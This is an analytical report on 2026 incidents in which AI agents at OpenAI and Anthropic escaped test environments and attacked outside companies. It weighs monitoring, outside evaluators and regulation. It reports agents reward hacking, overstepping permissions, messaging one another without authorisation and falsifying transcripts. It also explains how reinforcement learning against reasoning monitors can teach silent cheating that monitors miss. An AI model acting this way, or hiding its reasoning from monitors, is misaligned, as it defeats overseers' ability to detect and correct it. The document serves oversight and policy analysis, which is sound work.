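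Monitors should still read the agent's reasoning. In the research model's run, the monitor flagged nothing in the actions or results, and it would probably have missed the incident if the agent had not noticed the harm and written about it. A sensible response is to run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and to investigate if either check raises an alarm. This would roughly double the amount of monitoring and add to the false alarms. Anthropic is working on making its offline monitor harder to mislead, and in the meantime has added another monitor with instructions aimed at such incidents.

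The choice of model for the monitor may matter too. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) points out that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. A monitor trained much like the agent may share the agent's readiness to assume that a run is simulated. Anthropic's test does not show this, but the company could check by giving the same transcript to a monitor built on another developer's model.

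Tests on known incidents tend to overstate how well a monitor will work, because the next incident may involve behaviour that nobody has told it to look for. Anthropic built its live monitors after it had found its first three incidents, and OpenAI improved its own with the Hugging Face attack in mind, so it is not very surprising that the monitors then caught those incidents.

Three incidents is also a very small sample. A monitor that detects only 63% of such attacks has a one-in-four chance of catching all three. And transcripts that all contain attacks cannot be used to measure how often the monitor would stop a harmless run.

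Retrospective tests also assume that the monitor was switched on. monika_j and Hobbhahn treat this as a separate claim for a developer to support, because monitors have to cover every setting in which agents work as well as detect misbehaviour there. OpenAI's July failure was partly due to a gap in coverage, and a better score on old transcripts would not fix that.

A fairer test would use incidents that the monitor's builders had not seen. Developers could exchange unpublished transcripts, and each could run its existing monitor on the other's transcripts before reading them. Anthropic has published the transcript of the PyPI run, which helps, but the case is so well known that builders have probably already adjusted their monitors to it. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood.

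### Monitoring during training

Monitoring poses a special problem in reinforcement learning, because a penalty from the monitor can teach the model to avoid detection.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a hard task. It works honestly in 900 and succeeds in 90 of them. In the other 100 it cheats, always successfully, and in 80 of those it describes the cheating in its reasoning. A monitor that reads the reasoning catches these 80 and sets their score to zero, but the other 20, where the model cheats silently, keep their reward. If each approach's share of the next round equals its share of the rewarded runs, silent cheating rises from 2% of attempts to 18% (20 out of 110), and open cheating disappears. The monitor's alerts fall from 80 to zero, so the developer could easily think the cheating has stopped.

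In this example, the model cheats in 18% of attempts. Without the monitor, it would have cheated in 53% (100 out of 190). But the monitor cannot detect the cheating that remains, and the model may also stay silent about cheating in later work, where a similar monitor would miss it again. Guan, Wang and colleagues warn in *Monitoring Monitorability* that the ability to monitor reasoning may be fragile under different training procedures.

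Anthropic changed its classifier for use in training to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. A developer could try to avoid that incentive by using the monitor only to stop dangerous runs and alert staff, and by leaving flagged runs out of training. Some incentive would remain, because cheating that the monitor missed would still be rewarded. Withdrawing the whole task and repairing it is better, because then no attempt at it is rewarded. That requires people to examine the flagged tasks, and Anthropic has already struggled to keep up with them.

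OpenAI is deliberately making some judgements about behaviour part of the score, by extending its use of reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour and graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. The case for such graders is that a developer who never penalises cheating will end up rewarding it. The model has little reason to change how it reasons if the reward models and graders read only its actions, but if they also read its reasoning, it could learn to leave out the incriminating parts.

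OpenAI is also setting thresholds for acting on problems it finds during training. Depending on severity, it would contain the problem immediately, correct it while training continues, or correct it before the next training run. Waiting for the next run seems safe only for mild problems, because the model keeps learning in the meantime.

### Computing costs and false alarms

OpenAI says it is putting significantly more computing power into monitoring, but gives no figures. The computing power needed depends heavily on how often the monitor reads the run. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to the transcript. A monitor that rereads everything after each step processes about 500 million tokens to check a transcript of one million. If it reads only after every 50 steps, it processes about 10.5 million, but the agent can take up to 50 steps before the next check. Storing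 the results of earlier readings reduces the computation needed for rereading. A developer can also use a filter that needs little computation to select what a more computationally demanding model reads. When Anthropic searched 481 million old transcripts, it passed only about 2% of them to Claude.

METR and Redwood's investigation used about $300 of computing credits per transcript, which gives a rough idea of the cost of close reading. At that price, reading 20,000 runs would cost around $6 million. A routine monitor should be much cheaper, since the investigators were trying to explain the agents' behaviour as well as detect it.

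Setting up the monitors has also taken research time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The company used the pause partly to extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it tested models and safeguards at a smaller scale.

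False alarms take up staff time. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs go wrong, and a monitor catches nine of them but also flags 1% of the harmless runs. Staff then receive about 109 alerts, of which 100 are false. At half an hour each, reviewing the alerts takes about 55 hours. More seriously, people who see 11 false alarms for every real one may start dismissing alerts quickly, as some of Anthropic's reviewers did with correct warnings about training environments.

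False alarms are a bigger problem in long runs if a single flag ends the run. A monitor that wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless actions would wrongly end about 25% of runs of 289 actions, the average for Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitGym, and about 85% of runs as long as the PyPI run, which had nearly 1,900. To keep the second figure below 5%, the monitor could raise only one false alarm in about 37,000 actions. The real figures would be lower if false alarms cluster in certain runs, as they probably do, but a monitor that works well on short tests may still be unusable on long ones.

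Losing so many runs would also distort the measurement, particularly if the monitor tended to stop the most inventive ones. A tester can lose fewer runs by having the harness pause the agent and save its state, so that a person can restart it after a false alarm. A fairly high rate of false alarms is then worth accepting in an evaluation, because the tester can resume or repeat a harmless run but cannot undo a break-in at another company.

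## Who checks the developers

Developers choose their own monitors, decide which alerts matter, and write most of the public accounts of what went wrong. Critics think this requires too much trust in the developers. Outsiders have checked some of the developers' claims, but nearly always at the developers' invitation. Legislators wrote most of the relevant laws to address other dangers.

### Safeguards switched off inside the companies

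Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who study AI policy at the think tank GovAI, made the broadest charge at a briefing in Washington on 29 September. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Chan as saying that, for models inside the companies, "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan added that these models may not have gone through much safety testing, and that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not reflect how they have used the model. He called the missing safeguards "potentially a factor" in recent incidents but did not name any.

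The companies do not dispute that safeguards were off in the tests. They argue that a filtered model shows little of its hacking skill, which is a reason to remove the filters but not to run without a monitor. Both companies have since added live monitors, which comes close to admitting that the tests should have had them.

Chan also makes a good point about unrepresentative evaluations. An evaluation of the finished product, with its filters and instructions in place, is useful to customers but is a poor guide to how the same model behaves when it works inside the company for days with a bare prompt. The attack on Hugging Face happened under those conditions.

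Gioino reports that in late September, a month after publishing its plan of action, OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months. The escape suggests that OpenAI kept running risky agents before the new protections were ready. It does not prove that the plan will fail, because much of the plan was still unfinished in August.

### Late and incomplete disclosure

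On 21 July, the public learned of OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face break-in, and roughly a week later it learned about a second company. It did not learn until 26 August that OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in May. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed an attack that had happened in April.

Both companies can say that they disclosed what had happened within about a week of understanding it. That is a good defense against a charge of concealment but a weak one against a charge of negligence, because most of the delay came from not examining records and warnings they already had.

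Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complains that OpenAI's technical report contains almost none of the agents' own words and nothing about what employees were thinking. OpenAI plausibly left out the agents' words because rivals could learn from its models' raw reasoning, which is also why it limited METR to thirty direct quotations from that reasoning. Trade secrets don't explain the silence about employees' decisions, but legal caution might, because Alabama had announced a subpoena two days before the report came out.

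*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) notes that several outside experts thought the episode might have reached the level that OpenAI's safety policy calls "critical". At that level, the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. By 29 July, OpenAI had not said whether it agreed with the experts. It had sensibly deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it. But a pledge to pause gives much less assurance if the company alone decides, without explanation, whether an incident triggers it.

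### Warnings that nobody acted on

A more serious charge is that people inside OpenAI warned about how the company trained its models and that their managers ignored them. OpenAI has admitted some of this, but some remains unproven.

OpenAI has admitted that its staff saw agents misbehaving in May and June, but says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the messages between agents. By this account, the leaders did not ignore a warning they had received. But OpenAI is still admitting that warnings did not reach them, which is nearly as bad in a company running tens of thousands of agents.

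According to Gizmodo (2026), Alabama has demanded the names of anyone who raised concerns about the training before the incident. The demand shows what the state's lawyers want to find out, not that anyone raised concerns. An anonymous claim that someone did would be weak evidence unless it included at least a date and an account of the warning.

### A deep problem or a list of repairs

Mowshowitz's larger objection is that OpenAI treats a deep problem as routine engineering. OpenAI traced the attack to reward hacking, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised messages, and agents adopting one another's goals. It described this combination as rare and unexpected.

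Mowshowitz replies that the causes were connected. Large collections of tasks will always include some impossible ones, and developers deliberately train agents to persist. He argues that this combination leads agents to cheat and to ask one another for help cheating. If he is right, the same combination will recur in other forms, and closing loopholes one at a time would not remove a model's tendency to exploit the next one.

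He thought OpenAI's planned changes to training were better than he had expected, but he doubts whether this approach can keep working as models become more capable. OpenAI accepts that future incidents may look different and says its priority is to develop techniques that work against unforeseen misbehaviour. It is training models to report a broken task or stop safely, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources.

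The disagreement is partly testable. If routine repairs are enough, models trained with them should also behave well in situations unlike the ones that prompted the repairs. The results so far are mixed. GPT-6 Astra went out of scope more often than OpenAI's older models in AISI's tests. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in AISI's replay, but that may be because it suspected it was being tested.

Mowshowitz expects more from Anthropic's approach of giving a model good character than from correcting behaviours one by one. Mythos 5 is an awkward case for that view, since it did worst of the eight Claude models in Anthropic's hacking simulation. Anthropic attributes this to having left out some alignment training. Mowshowitz could therefore say that the company had not fully applied its own method, though that explanation also makes the failure sound much like a routine mistake.

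### Ordinary mistakes and good publicity

Other critics think the companies have made too much of the incidents. A shared login, an open internet connection and an alert that staff dismiss without checking are familiar security failures that can occur without any AI. On this view, talk of misaligned agents lets managers blame a model for their own decisions.

A developer's report on its own incident can also make its product sound impressive. OpenAI described the break-in as the first known case of an "automated agent collective" attacking without authorisation, and drew lessons for every organisation's defences. Even Mowshowitz, who takes the danger very seriously, thought that part of the report read like an indirect sales pitch.

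Fixing the security errors earlier would have prevented most of the harm. The errors explain how the agents got out of the sandbox, but not why hundreds of them attacked a company after many had recognised that they lacked permission, since ordinary software in the same sandbox would not have done so.

The order of events is evidence against the publicity theory. As Nolan notes, Hugging Face had itself detected the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI therefore had little choice but to disclose it, and the disclosure led to a subpoena. The company did try to present this forced admission favorably in its first post, which is a reason to discount some of the wording, but the evidence for the break-in comes from Hugging Face as well as OpenAI.

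### What outside investigators could see

Three researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days on site at OpenAI. OpenAI first arranged two days at the end of July, then invited them back twice in August, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. METR took no payment apart from the computing credits it used.

The agreement covered 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and repairs. The researchers could therefore establish much of what the agents did to Hugging Face and the reasons they gave, but could not examine what training had taught the agents or why staff had let the runs continue.

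They also did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their task. This left at least one apparent conflict unresolved. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI wrote that no attempt it observed had changed the logs its monitors and graders read. Both statements may be true, because they may refer to different records or kinds of falsification, but no outsider had the job of comparing them.

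METR also acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and its researchers knew that their report could discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators. METR says this affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. Any investigator who needs a developer's invitation has the same conflict of interest.

Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate its incidents for a longer period of eight weeks, with a possible extension. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published the results.

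Two other METR reviews of Anthropic, separate from the investigation of the break-ins, came out in the autumn. Together they show how much an outside review depends on the terms of access and publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report of August. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it. METR's researchers had much deeper access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing.

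Readers could therefore read the light review in full but could not inspect most of the basis for the deep one. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. That is a fair concern in a study of how AI accelerates AI research, but it would be a much weaker reason to withhold evidence about a break-in.

### Examining a model before it is finished

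Outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the attack, so pre-release tests would not have included it. The attack also came about a month after the model's training began. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, put the point more generally in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026): "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm".

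Apollo Research had already made a more technical argument in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), published on 5 July, four days before the attack began. The paper concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A scheming model can pass a final test only if it is good at judging when to behave well and the testers cannot follow its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do elsewhere. A version saved earlier in training may be worse at judging this, or its reasoning may be easier to follow, so testers may have a better chance of catching it. Apollo is very uncertain whether this would happen in practice, but thinks the possibility alone is reason enough to examine earlier versions.

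The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly wrote out their plans, so they were not skilled schemers of this kind. But OpenAI found afterwards that cheating and probing had increased during training, and an outsider with access to the training records could have seen that increase as it happened.

Apollo proposes that outsiders gain access in stages.

| Stage | What outsiders examine | What they might find | Main obstacle |
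|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of saved versions | Behaviour and reasoning at several points in training | A tendency that later disappears from view | A rival could use large amounts of the reasoning to copy the model |
| Data inspection | Training examples, environments, scoring and recorded runs | Whether training rewarded the tendency, and where | Outsiders learn the developer's methods |
| Process review | A record of the problems the developer noticed and how it responded | Whether repeated corrections mainly taught the model to look good | Nobody yet knows how much correction is too much |

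A developer can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much leaves them. A valuable method that can be explained in two sentences is harder to protect, because an evaluator who reads it will still know it after the review. Apollo points out that financial auditors and security firms already handle such secrets under confidentiality agreements. Apollo also expects these reviews to delay releases less than final tests do, because evaluators can work during training.

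Apollo plans to offer such reviews itself, so it has an interest in the demand for them. Its best argument, which does not depend on trusting Apollo, is that developers already look for faults that make a model less useful but have less reason to search for hidden ones.

More access would also require more evaluators with more resources. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that METR, Apollo and the US government's own testing centre lack the time and access for rigorous tests. Evaluators are also short of money. One told Axios that responsibly testing whether models can exploit unpublished flaws would mean buying information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. A leading AI company, which Axios does not name, replied that its model could simply search for new flaws on the open internet.

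### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies promised something close to the embedded evaluations Apollo Research wanted, in which evaluators work inside a developer and have access like an employee's to its training, tests and internal use of models. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the promise but warns that it may achieve little if evaluators don't get enough access or their findings don't influence decisions.

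Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving this kind of access. Anthropic was also in early discussions with several other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face. It argues that it cannot publish all its safety evidence, because some would help attackers or competitors, so outsiders should see the evidence and publish their conclusions. It says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

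OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how six people will work inside the company for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect it in the models' reasoning. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and set its own priorities within it. This will give METR access to some of the kind of training evidence that its August investigation excluded.

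Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September. Altman promised employee-level access, but OpenAI now sets each evaluator's access according to what it thinks the assessment requires. Mowshowitz hopes the pilot will lead to the access Altman promised.

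Apollo's publication terms are fairly good. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers could learn quite a lot if OpenAI refuses often.

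Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is less useful as an independent check. The remaining organisation is Transluce.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months, and clear routes for escalating a concern. Four months of access is a start toward continuous assessment. The escalation routes may matter more for long unsupervised runs. OpenAI's own employees had all the access they needed in May and June, and the runs continued. An embedded evaluator who could only write a report months later would have seen the runs but been unable to stop them.

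### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

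The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The two accounts are partly compatible. An employee can break the rules on sharing information while doing work the company asked for, and enforcing a genuine rule can still frighten everyone else. The researchers' messages to METR would probably settle much of the dispute, but outsiders cannot judge it without seeing them.

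The effect on colleagues matters whichever side is right. Embedded evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look. If staff think they could lose their jobs for talking to an evaluator, they will say less, and formal access to documents will not fully make up for what they leave out. OpenAI could reduce this risk by publishing what employees may tell evaluators and by stating that it will not dismiss anyone for good-faith mistakes.

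### What American states can demand

The Iowa Attorney General led a coalition of 15 states that wrote to OpenAI on 4 August. They asked the company to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers, and stop the kind of tests that led to the break-in until it could show they were under control. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, was not among the 15. Such a letter can be a step toward legal action, but it does not compel the company to act.

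The Alabama Attorney General (2026) went further on 24 August, announcing a subpoena that required OpenAI to hand over documents about the intrusion, the tests and the company's safety measures by 14 September. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that the subpoena relies on a single state law against deceptive trade practices. The coalition's letter had suggested that OpenAI might also have broken federal and privacy laws, but the subpoena cites none of those. Two of its sixteen requests do extend to other incidents in which OpenAI's agents used exposed credentials or broke into computers.

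A law against deceiving consumers is an odd fit for this case, because OpenAI never sold the research model and the agents' main victim was another company. Alabama may find it easier to argue that OpenAI misled its customers about safety than that the attack was a deceptive practice. The subpoena could still be valuable because it covers evidence that METR's agreement excluded, including evidence about what employees knew.

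The coalition wanted OpenAI to protect people who report problems, but Alabama now wants their names. If those names became public, or reached managers who did not already know them, other employees might also become less willing to report concerns.

California's SB 53 is aimed more directly at AI developers. As enacted in 2025, it requires them to report a "critical safety incident" involving one of their most powerful models to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The duty applies whether or not the developer has released the model, so it can cover incidents in internal tests.

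But the definition is narrow. It covers stolen or altered model weights and loss of control over a model, but only when these cause death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in property damage. The Hugging Face attack met none of these conditions.

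The remaining category, which fits better, requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in tests designed to provoke it does not count. ExploitGym measures hacking skill, so that exception probably would not cover agents that tried to deceive its scorer. It is less clear whether deceiving the scorer amounts to getting around the developer's controls, and whether the attack showed a large enough increase in catastrophic risk. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that the incident revealed nothing important about such risks, because it called the incident a "warning shot".

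If the incident qualified, OpenAI had until 4 August to report it, counting 15 days from when it linked its tests to Hugging Face. The public may never learn whether the company filed a report, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public-records law.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Such a summary could alert officials to dangerous test conditions before an incident. But the developer writes it, and the law does not require an outside evaluator to check it.

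The law's whistleblower protection covers safety staff who take certain serious concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. It does not cover staff who take them to an independent evaluator such as METR, a gap that bears on the OpenAI dispute. A state that wants embedded evaluators to work could extend the protection to concerns reported to them.

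### The European research exemption

The European Commission has stronger powers than any of these states. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December, says the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December.

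Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act does not cover these tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a provider puts a model on the market or into service. This lets researchers test unfinished ideas without first meeting the rules for products. The tests at OpenAI and Anthropic were a form of research.

However, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The developers can argue that they intended to test in a closed environment, and the Commission can reply that the agents were acting on real companies' computers. A strict reading would favour the developers, since the rule seems to be about tests that somebody deliberately conducts in the real world. But that reading would reward carelessness by letting a developer escape the law because its containment failed.

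The exemption best fits OpenAI's unreleased research model, but some of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released. If OpenAI had already put Sol on the European market, it would be much harder to argue that the model was still only a research project. Once one of the most capable models is on that market, its provider has to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

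The companies may have another defence, because most of the known break-ins happened before the Commission gained its new powers. An investigation could still establish how the companies run their tests now, which may be more useful to the public than a fine for what happened in July.

### Proposals to slow down

Some critics and many people inside the companies think better checks will not be enough if AI development keeps accelerating. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories by 2 August.

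The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but it does not ask anyone to stop development. The signatories mainly worry that AI could soon speed up its own development faster than people can understand or control the results. A pacing tool might, for example, let one country verify that another had slowed its largest training runs.

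OpenAI supported the letter as a company. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it accepted that the world may "at some point in the future" need to pace AI progress. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman had discussed this need with White House officials. Some employees wanted more, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the AI race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for a coordinated slowdown.

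In September, five state lawmakers called on the companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing that outsiders could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The lawmakers, from New York, Illinois and California, had sponsored their states' AI safety laws. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not want the framework to replace legislation.

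The most common objection is that a company that slows down alone falls behind. Axios describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone slowed down. If that is right, an agreement would need penalties as well as verification, because a company would still gain by racing after confirming that its rivals had slowed. If each company would rather slow down if the others do, as the letter implies, the problem is mainly a lack of trust, and reliable verification could solve much of it. Embedded evaluators are a natural way to start, since somebody has to see what happens inside each company.

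Money is another obstacle to slowing AI development. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that a record one-third of American wealth is in those shares. A slowdown could hurt many people who have nothing to do with AI companies. This is a good reason to design a slowdown carefully and announce its conditions in advance, but it is also risky for the market to depend on nobody ever slowing down.

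The objection about China is harder to answer. Chinese developers publish strong models that anyone can download, so an agreement among American companies might only help their competitors catch up. The letter therefore calls for an international effort, and some experts propose mutual limits and inspections like those in nuclear arms control. But training runs are harder to inspect than missiles, and neither government can easily prove that it isn't hiding any runs.

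These objections are weak against a narrower slowdown, in which companies delay only the riskiest tests until they have sealed the environments and can monitor them. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all paused some tests in 2026 without waiting for their rivals. Delaying a hacking evaluation by a few weeks hurts a company far less than holding back a new model, and a company can review its own alerts without a treaty with China.
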